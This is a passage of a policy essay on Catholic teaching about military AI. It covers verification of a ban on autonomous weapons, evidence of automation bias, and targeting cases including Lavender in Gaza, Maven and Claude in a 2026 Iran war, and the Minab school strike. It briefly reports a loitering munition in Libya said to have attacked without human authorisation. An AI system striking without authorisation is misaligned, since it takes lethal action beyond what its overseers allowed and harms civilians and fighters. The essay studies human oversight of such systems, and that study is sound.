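Still, the evidence of November suggests that staying in the CCW would not produce a treaty that includes Russia. States can also finish a text outside the CCW while the expert group continues. The main drawback is that small delegations would have to divide their attention between two sets of talks. The Vatican has already promoted a less formal text outside the CCW. In July 2026 it backed an international declaration in Rome that proposes limits on military AI and steps towards nuclear disarmament, according to InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional*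 (2026).

### Inspecting software

Any treaty that bans a kind of software will be hard to verify. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and differ only in whether the program waits for an operator's approval. The owner could change that program within hours of an inspection. A ban on targeting people raises a further difficulty, because a weapon has to recognise people to avoid them, and its owner can use the same software to attack them. An inspector who found this software in a drone would not know which purpose it served.

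Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record the evidence that a person had controlled each attack, such as the operator's video and commands. It would keep the recording secret but give an outside body a hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If inspectors later investigated a suspicious strike, the army would have to produce the recording, and they could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it.

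The method would also work for software. A state could deposit the hash of an approved program, and inspectors could compare it with the hash of the program in a weapon they examined. They would learn nothing this way about weapons the state had hidden or strikes it had never recorded.

Examining wreckage can fill some of that gap. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that it had examined a Russian drone, the V2U, and found a small computer on board that could search for and select targets. An enemy has good reason to look for such evidence, but also a reason to exaggerate it. Wreckage also becomes available only once the weapon is in use.

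States have often accepted bans that they could not fully verify. The protocol on blinding lasers provides for no inspections, and members of the mine ban mostly rely on one another's reports. Those treaties have worked reasonably well where armies did not much want the weapon. Cheating matters more with autonomous weapons, because a state that kept them could gain a real advantage over one that gave them up. The Holy See's proposed ban on expected accidents would be even harder to verify, since inspectors would need to know where an army planned to fight.

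A more promising approach is to build the human role into the hardware, so that a warhead cannot arm until it receives an operator's coded authorisation for that attack. Inspectors could test a sample of weapons by withholding the code. But the weapon would need a radio link at the moment of attack, so jamming would disable it, a problem armies in Ukraine are trying to avoid. Even if the link held, the codes would prove only that somebody had authorised each strike, not that the person had looked at the target.

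## Evidence that a human approver may not be deciding

An operator can authorise a strike without deciding anything. One test is whether she would have rejected a bad target. If she would have approved a strike on a farmer's lorry whatever the camera showed, the software's recommendation determined the outcome. Her approval rate is not enough to establish this, because an operator who approves 99 targets in 100 may be careless or may have a very good list. The useful evidence is how she responded when the recommendation was wrong.

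### How an approval loses its content

Suppose ten officers, each working an eight-hour shift, share a list of 600 targets a day. They have eight minutes for each target. If new software triples the list and the army adds no officers, they have less than three, which is hardly enough to find an older satellite picture and compare it with the new one.

A long list also makes mistakes harder to see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for particular objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An officer checking a machine's work is also looking for rare errors, which become rarer as the machine improves.

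An officer who sees only a score of 0.91 can't judge the machine's reasons, so she needs her own evidence to disagree. Showing her the reasons may not help. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The consequences of disagreeing can also deter a human approver. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Disagreeing meant only a little extra work in that study, but in an army it may end a career. In a CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen recalls that General Jeffrey Kruse lost his post as director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency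 (DIA) after the agency contradicted President Trump's account of the damage to Iran's nuclear sites. Because that dispute was about damage rather than a proposed target, it is only indirect evidence of pressure on the people who vet targets.

People may defer to a machine out of automation bias even when they have time, reasons and nothing to fear. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, describes a simulated flight task in which students who watched the gauges without an automated aid caught 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Students with an aid caught only 59 per cent of the same events when it failed to flag them.

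Deferring to software for years may also weaken an officer's ability to disagree with it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition by practising it, and that officers who defer get less practice. This is plausible, but the argument rests on military theory rather than measurement.

### Robots that disagreed at random

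*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a decision to kill. Each participant saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this twelve times.

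The robot introduced itself as fallible and said the final decision belonged to the participant, but it did not say that its opinions were random.

| | Experiment 1: 135 people, in a laboratory | Experiment 2: 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
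| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that used a text box and 68 per cent of those with a talking humanoid.

The participants were not indifferent to killing. They had seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and they were less likely to change their minds when they had first identified the target as civilians. Those who kept their initial judgment when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it from the start.

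A participant who was barely 50 per cent sure of an answer, and who thought the robot was better at the task, could sensibly change it to match the robot's. The mistake was to think the robot was better, since participants never learned whether it had been right. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues also warn that they did not design the task to resemble real targeting, in which analysts judge what an image shows and do not have to remember a symbol. No participant worked with a human partner, so the results cannot show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague.

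### Knowledge, profession and newer models

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a broader public and compared advice from an AI with advice from a human analyst. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some heard that their adviser was highly competent, and others heard that it was less competent.

In the final version of their study, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true in armies, a one-day course could make an officer more prone to this bias. The study did not test this, because it compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

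People's attitudes toward AI, as well as their knowledge, seem to affect how well they judge its guidance. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and computer-generated faces in which people with a positive view of AI were at higher risk of being misled by its guidance.

Both experts and novices show automation bias, according to *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues extended this finding to language models in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from GPT-4o. Doctors who saw only sound advice scored about 85 per cent, and those who saw deliberate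 errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent. Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, but a reviewer may catch a smaller share of them because they are rarer and probably more plausible.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), however, found in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which an algorithm had helped label thousands of parents as benefit cheats, which may have made them wary. People may defer to advice in general, in which case an army would have much the same problem with a human analyst's list.

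There is less evidence about military officers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed colleagues at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they tended to support AI weapons they did not fully trust. That suggests some scepticism, but a questionnaire can't show what a sceptical officer does at the end of a night shift with 200 targets left to review. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure among the factors that make such decisions less reliable. Most experiments reproduce none of these.

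### One minute for a Patriot crew

The Patriot shootdowns of March and April 2003 involved trained soldiers in a real war. According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the battery's computer classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, because it was descending on a similar path. The jet did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their full communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily compare the computer's picture with anyone else's.

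A person had to approve that shot and did, but the human role in the second accident was smaller. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a battery detected a false track that looked like an incoming missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready while she waited to see what happened. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired and killed a US Navy pilot.

The soldiers at the battery had reason to act quickly, because a minute's hesitation might have killed them if the track had been a real missile. But acting within that minute left them almost no way to discover the computer's mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also concluded in 2005 that crews of the largely automatic Patriot system had learned to trust its software.

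### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *'Lavender'*, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's report on a system that the Israeli army used to list suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to him anonymously, and every figure here comes from them. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians. A check of several hundred names had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles.

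At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The check on sex would catch the machine's mistakes about women but none about men. If the 10 per cent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it. Nobody has shown that it did, or how many of those people the army attacked.

The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Analysts subject to that rule could still spend 20 seconds on a target, so the denial does not directly contradict the officers on that point. Six first-hand accounts are better evidence than one, but the six officers may have worked in the same few units, and the army holds the records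 of how long reviewers actually spent.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, cites press reports that American forces had more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It also cites an official fact sheet that gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

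The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, was central to this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post article based on more than a dozen anonymous sources, Maven suggested targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that did not recommend targets directly.

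Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, said on the record that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the normal process, intelligence staff compile the targets, specialists match each to a weapon, lawyers review it, and a senior commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Planners had spent years on some of these targets, and one approval can cover many, so a rate of 340 a day does not mean that a commander spent four minutes on each.

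*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the Maven Smart System largely did as its programmers intended and that the people involved may have been unable to keep up. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A Pentagon official said that month that more than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

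### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, estimated about 120 children. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 it had three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The DIA's target data still labelled it as military.

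In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) quotes former officials and unnamed people with knowledge of the campaign. They blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list, though many other people blamed AI. They thought software would have been less likely to make this error, because an internet search would have turned up the school. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list before Maven.

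In July, CNN reported that, according to three anonymous sources, senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the targeting platform. If this is right, the failure was almost the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the software's warnings in their hurry.

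An analyst had also noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Los Angeles Times reported that nobody saw the analyst's note because the military's systems did not exchange data. In a July letter, Senator Kaine instead asked why the Pentagon had ignored the analyst's concerns and what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). The difference matters because a military can connect its databases more easily than it can end a habit of ignoring warnings.

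Defense One goes further and infers from the strike that targets moved faster than people could validate them. Haste on the first day fits that inference, but the label had been wrong for about ten years, so there had been time to check it. The evidence better supports the conclusion that several people approved a target none of them had recently looked at. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

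### What the machine brings to a person's attention

Software can shape even a decision that a person takes seriously. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs an incident from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. An early version of Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle carried three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The account of Maven's part in the attack comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

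The commander may have thought hard before giving the order, but he would not have considered that vehicle if the software had not picked it out. The software had evidently found nothing to suggest that the men were civilians.

In Ukraine, the best-documented use of AI comes later in the attack, after a pilot has picked a target on video. Software then steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the pilot's link to it. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 or 20 per cent to about 70 or 80. Because the pilot has seen and chosen the target, this is weaker evidence of empty approval than anything from Gaza or Iran. It would become stronger if the software also proposed targets and each pilot flew many drones at once.

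### Approval before software

People also approve things without reading them when no machine is involved. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley studied electronic applications for search warrants in the US state of Utah. Judges approved 98 per cent of them. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Police officers wrote these applications, and the judges were not in combat.

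Wars offer similar examples. In May 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, but had located the agency by a crude method based on street numbers. The databases that should have caught the mistake still showed the embassy at its old address. Officials at several levels approved the strike, and one intelligence officer's doubts did not stop it. What happened at Minab was similar, apart from the software.

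Soldiers can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Ramos (2026) acknowledges in his title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, that people make fatal mistakes too, but he argues for human judgement from his experience as a US Ranger in Afghanistan, including a 27-hour firefight in 2009.

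Removing the software would not necessarily restore careful approvals. Human analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. But careless approval has wider effects with software, because an officer who skims a list of 1,000 targets repeats the software's mistake wherever it occurs, while a judge who skims a warrant affects one house.

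### When people catch the mistake

The usual example of successful review is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning computer reported an American missile launch in September 1983. He judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack (Keating 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). He thought a real first strike would involve many more than the five missiles the computer showed, and ground radars had detected nothing. He had independent evidence, a theory of what a real attack would look like and the nerve to act on them, and few people who approve targets have all three.

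Experiments suggest some ways to improve human review. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made people think for themselves, for example by choosing an answer before they saw the AI's. This reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, although people liked these designs least.

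Deciding first is not enough by itself. Everyone in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues decided first, and most still gave way to the robot. They may have done so because the symbol had already vanished. Participants could look at the image for as long as they liked, but nothing in it showed whether they or the robot had been right. An officer who can reopen the video or call an observer on the ground is better able to check, if she has time.

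Airports use a more direct method. Their X-ray machines sometimps project an image of a gun or bomb into an ordinary bag, which keeps screeners alert and shows supervisors how many threats they miss. An army could similarly add targets that officers should reject, such as a clinic or a farmer's lorry, to the lists they review, and lock those entries so that they can't reach a weapon. The share that officers rejected would show whether they were deciding. Stale data has a simpler remedy. The alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed before Minab could have blocked approval until an analyst had looked at a current photograph.

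## Does the Holy See's idea of control rule out a rubber stamp?

An army could start testing its reviewers with planted errors without waiting for a treaty. The Holy See's teaching could require this kind of testing only if it covers software that merely proposes targets.

### A list is not a weapon

The bans that the Holy See has requested would not cover such software. In an October statement in New York, the Holy See (2025) demanded "meaningful human control and oversight" of weapons systems, and the ban it proposed in November 2026 also concerns autonomous weapons. A program that ranks names for an officer does not launch a weapon, so an army could accept the ban in full and continue approving a name every twenty seconds.

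The omission is serious. In *L’uso dell’intelligenza artificiale nei conflitti armati contemporanei*, an Italian survey of the law, Pertile (2026) attributes many of the gravest legal problems in current targeting to decision-support systems. The software can prepare so many decisions so quickly that nobody effectively controls them.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Francis approved, is ambiguous on this point. Aleteia (2026) quotes its description of autonomous weapons as "capable of identifying and striking targets without direct human intervention". Software that only gives an officer a list of targets falls outside that description, because it does not strike them and his approval is a direct intervention, even if he gives it without thinking. But the note also quotes Francis's view that remotely controlled weapons had made people less aware of the devastation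 those weapons cause and of their own responsibility for it. A person fires each of those weapons, so the Vatican had already accepted that someone can be in charge of a weapon and still be too detached from the killing.

In a more general passage of the note, the Vatican says that people remain responsible for decisions they make using AI and warns them not to depend on it too much. That applies to a targeting officer as much as to a doctor, but the warning does not appear in the note's discussion of weapons.

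*Magnifica Humanitas* covers target lists more clearly. Leo XIV says that nobody may delegate lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes", which rules out relying on a ranking that nobody can explain, even if a person signs at the end, as well as a weapon that fires by itself. In paragraph 198, which the USCCB quotes, Leo also criticises AI for "transforming defense into threat prediction and thus reducing victims to data". A program that scores men by how likely they are to be fighters is predicting threats. In another passage, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The pope’s mandate on AI is a moral safeguard for our times*, he demands "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI "in warfare", which is broader than AI in weapons.

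Leo also requires the decision to remain under effective human control, so a defence ministry may be delegating it even if the software officially only advises and an officer decides. If the officer would have approved whatever appeared on his screen, his approval is a formality and the ministry has delegated the decision to the software.

Leo XIV's October 2026 address supports this reading, though the English and Italian versions differ. In the English that Catholic Culture quotes, his example of someone reduced to data is a person "placed on a target list". The Vatican's Italian text has *lista di soggetti sospetti*, a list of suspects, which sounds more like police work. The English may be closer to what he said, since he is American and was addressing scientists from many countries. Either way, he demanded human control over every decision about the use of force but encouraged a ban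 only on lethal autonomous weapons.

The moral teaching is therefore wider than the proposed ban, and much Catholic commentary has concentrated on the weapons the ban would cover. The American bishops' guide contrasts "killer bots" with drones that people control, but does not discuss software that chooses the drones' targets. Owuamanam, in the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), cites Libya in 2020, where a loitering munition reportedly attacked retreating fighters without anyone authorising the strike. The UN experts who described the incident left it unclear whether the weapon was choosing its own targets. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, objects to giving the power to kill to a machine that has no conscience and no understanding of human dignity. An officer who rubber-stamps a list of targets has both, at least in principle, so the objection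 does not apply to him.

### One hundred targets

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong, and one officer has to check them all. Suppose also that the officer never rejects a correct target. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Hasty review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each target | 20 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Time for the whole list | 33 minutes | 25 hours |
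| Wrong targets caught | 1 | 8 |
| Targets approved | 99 | 92 |
| Wrong strikes that remain | 9 | 2 |

A human approves every strike in both columns. The careful review takes about twenty-four and a half hours longer and prevents seven wrong strikes, which is about three and a half hours of an officer's time for each strike prevented. If a wrong strike kills four people on average, the extra checking saves an average of at least one life per hour.

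Leo's criterion that people must have the time moral judgement needs applies directly to haste. It plainly condemns twenty seconds for a building that may have families inside, but it sets no minimum. A lawmaker who wanted to turn the criterion into a rule would have to answer several questions:

- When does the clock start? Fifteen minutes from the first alert may leave only two by the time the officer has found the right photographs.
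- Does the minimum apply to every target? An *average* of fifteen minutes would allow an hour on each of 20 targets and less than four minutes on each of the other 80.
- What must the officer do in that time? An army can make someone wait, but waiting isn't judging. The rule might require a recent image, a second source and an estimate of who is inside.
- When does an approval expire? By the end of a 25-hour review, the first approval is a day old, and a family may have moved into the building.
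- Who may shorten the time? A commander who is behind schedule may feel as hurried as a crew under missile attack.

An army might try to spend a minute reviewing each easy target and an hour on each hard one. Pertile thinks a cool head may be an advantage in fairly clear cases, but not in hard ones, such as judging whether a surrender is genuine or sparing a soldier who has not surrendered but can no longer fight. He adds that it is extremely difficult to predict which kind of case will arise in war. Someone would have to sort the targets before they were reviewed, and if software did this, it would determine how much human attention each one got.

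A long minimum checking time can also get people killed. A mobile rocket launcher might fire on a city and drive away while the officer is still checking it. But a building that has been on a target list for years will usually still be there in fifteen minutes, so rushing that check is much harder to justify.

### Enough officers for the list

None of Leo's criteria mentions the number of targets, but the criterion on time limits it indirectly, because a longer list leaves less time for each target. At fifteen minutes per target, one officer can review 32 targets in an eight-hour shift without a break. To review every target once, an army would need 11 officers for 340 targets a day, the average in the Iran campaign, and 32 officers for the 1,000 targets of the first day.

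Those are small numbers for a headquarters running a war, although trained reviewers may be scarce. If a general says there was no time to check the list, part of the reason may be that he had too few people checking it.

A rule based on Leo's criterion could forbid an army from acting on more proposals than its officers can properly review. That would make the software much less appealing to armies, which want it partly to handle more targets with fewer people. Pertile accepts that AI could help to verify targets but warns that this advantage can become a risk when an army uses AI to make more decisions faster.

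Leo also leaves open whether one approval may cover a whole list. A commander who spends an hour on a folder of 100 targets has 36 seconds for each. He need not be a rubber stamp if his staff have checked every target and he examines the doubtful ones, roughly as a minister signs a budget without adding up every column. The danger is that everyone assumes somebody else has checked. Leo's chain of responsibility would identify all these people afterwards, but he doesn't require at least one of them to examine each target before the strike.

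### How opaque is too opaque?

Nobody can fully explain how a large learned model produces its results, so a strict reading of Leo's objection to "opaque" processes would keep all such models out of targeting, even one that only picks out photographs that contain vehicles.

Leo's word "processes" can be read more loosely, to include more than the model. Suppose software flags a lorry for reasons nobody can trace, and an officer then sees on clear video that it carries a rocket launcher. She can explain the decision without explaining the model. But if the software scores a man as a militant because of his phone contacts, and the officer has only the score, she cannot give any reason of her own for killing him.

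On this reading, an army would have to base every approval on evidence that a person can check independently of the score. The rule would allow a good deal of image recognition but forbid strikes on people identified as fighters only by a pattern in the data.

Pertile cites the philosopher Manuel Carabantes, who distinguishes three causes of opacity, namely deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how a machine processes information and how people think. An army could end concealment by giving reviewers access to its files, though intelligence agencies would be reluctant to reveal their sources to so many people. It could reduce ignorance by training users. Neither measure would necessarily remove the mismatch, and Leo does not say how much of it he would tolerate.

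A process can also be clear and still be wrong. Pertile treats poor or outdated data as a separate problem from opacity. At Minab, an officer could have understood a file that called the school a naval building. Leo's word in October, "informed", covers this failure better than "opaque" does, but only if an informed officer has to know how old the information is.

### An officer who wants to refuse

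Leo does not say whether control is still "effective" if an officer can stop a strike but expects to be punished for it. His appeal to conscience suggests that it is not, since an officer who expects to lose her post for disagreeing is hardly free to follow her conscience.

Catholic teaching expects soldiers to resist some orders. The Catechism says that "blind obedience" does not excuse those who carry out criminal ones. In January 2026 Archbishop Timothy Broglio, who oversaw Catholics in the US armed forces and their chaplains, told the BBC that troops could in conscience disobey an order to invade Greenland. He also recognised that refusing might put a soldier in an untenable position. An officer reviewing a list has less evidence to act on than a soldier whose order is plainly wrong. She may only doubt one photograph, and she may have thirty more to check before her shift ends.

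An army could relieve that pressure by making refusal routine. A rejection could stop the strike until a second person had examined the target, and the first officer would not have to defend herself to the commander who wanted the strike. She could also write a short reason for each approval and each rejection, so that approving a strike was no less work than rejecting it. Leo's wording supports such measures but does not specify any.

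Monitoring how often officers refuse is hard because the right rate depends on how accurate the list is. The careful reviewer in the example rejects 8 targets out of 100. If better software produced a list with only 2 wrong targets, a quota of 8 rejections would make her reject at least 6 correct ones. Leo was therefore right not to set a rate.

### Measuring self-awareness

The encyclical comes closest to describing automation bias with the word "self-aware". Maryann Cusimano Love, in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026), describes the encyclical as the first written in English, which makes it more likely that Leo chose the word deliberately and that it isn't a mistranslation of the Italian *consapevole*. She also quotes his warning at the launch that "when technology weakens our critical sense, peace itself is at risk". The Holy See's November paper contains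 a similar warning about formal oversight. Leo and his diplomats understood that a person can defer to a machine while officially controlling it.

Knowing about this tendency may not be enough to resist it. An officer can pass an exam on automation bias and still accept the machine's answer when she is tired. An army would need to test her at work, and planting errors is a practical way to do that. If it planted ten errors and the two reviewers performed as in the example, the hasty one would miss nine and the careful one would miss two.

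But this test poses a problem for the Holy See. Suppose a second program caught nine of the ten errors in under a minute. An army that judged reviewers only by errors caught would have good reason to replace the careful officer with the program. Leo would then have to object on principle, not because of the number of wrong strikes.

It would probably be best for the second program to look for errors and for the officer to decide whether each remaining strike was worth the harm it would do. Planted errors would reveal less about how well she makes that decision. It is easy to plant a clinic that she should reject, but much harder to plant a strike whose proportionality all reasonable officers would judge the same way.

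### What a government could claim

The hasty reviewer satisfies a rule that merely requires a human in the loop. But he does not meet the encyclical's standard, on a fair reading, because he has no time for moral judgement, cannot examine the reasons for the score and may not be thinking about what he is doing.

The Italian text of the October address strengthens this case. In it, the Holy See calls for control that is *efficace*, or successful, and the hasty reviewer's control is not successful, since he stops only one wrong strike in ten. The English text has the more ambiguous "effective", so the Italian is only supporting evidence.

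His government could still claim to comply by pointing out that he had taken a course, knew the software's limits, was named as the person responsible and took as much time as operations allowed. Leo sets no minimum time or training standard that would disprove the claim, and he gives no inspector the right to look at the records.

Sympathetic readers differ on what the encyclical allows. The Council on Foreign Relations' commentary praises it but cites Ukraine's use of AI with autonomous weapons as legitimate defence against Russia. If a supporter can reconcile the encyclical with autonomous weapons, a reluctant ministry should find it easy to reconcile it with a target list.

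Leo recognised part of this problem in October, when he called for effective international institutions and independent oversight, as Constantin reports in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (2026). An overseer with access to the logs would quickly notice that somebody had approved 99 targets in 33 minutes. But Leo did not say what access overseers should have, and armies rarely show such logs to outsiders.

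### Can moral teaching leave the numbers to law?

A defender of the encyclical can reply that moral teaching sets the aim and leaves the thresholds to lawmakers. A pope has no special knowledge of how long it takes to read an aerial photograph, and better cameras could soon make any figure he gave obsolete.

The Church does something similar in its own affairs. Canon law, not an encyclical, fixes the fast before communion at one hour. It also requires judges in Church courts to reach "moral certainty" before they decide a case. It sets no minimum time for this, but judges must base that certainty on the evidence and give reasons for their judgment. A judge who signed a verdict after twenty seconds because a clerk recommended it would break canon law as well as neglect his conscience.

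Secular law can also give such moral terms practical content, as Orrù (2026) argues about employment in *Intelligenza artificiale, dignità della persona e responsabilità umana nella governance tecnologica*. Orrù defines oversight as a real capacity to evaluate, correct and decide, rather than the formal presence of a person. Because of automation bias, Orrù adds, oversight also needs training and organisational arrangements that make control *effettivo e consapevole* (actual and aware), adjectives very close to Leo's.

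The European Union's AI Act offers an example of more exact rules. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two confirmations don't guarantee careful thought, but an inspector can check whether they took place. However, the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not require anyone to review a target chosen by such a system.

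The reply therefore works reasonably well for the encyclical, because lawmakers can turn its words into rules and a Catholic officer can apply them to her own conduct without waiting for a treaty. It is much weaker for the working papers in Geneva, where the Holy See is one of the parties negotiating the law. Its diplomats proposed technical conditions there in 2016. In the published accounts of their 2026 paper, they warn about formal oversight but do not propose a minimum review time, a test for reviewers or a rule for software that suggests targets.

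The diplomats may have had a tactical reason not to propose regulating decision-support software. The talks are about autonomous weapons, and powerful armies already use such software, so the proposal could have increased opposition. But the Holy See's paper came so late in the conference that the diplomats had little to lose by asking for more. They did ask for an international AI organisation, which was much further outside the subject of the talks than a limit on how fast an officer may approve targets.
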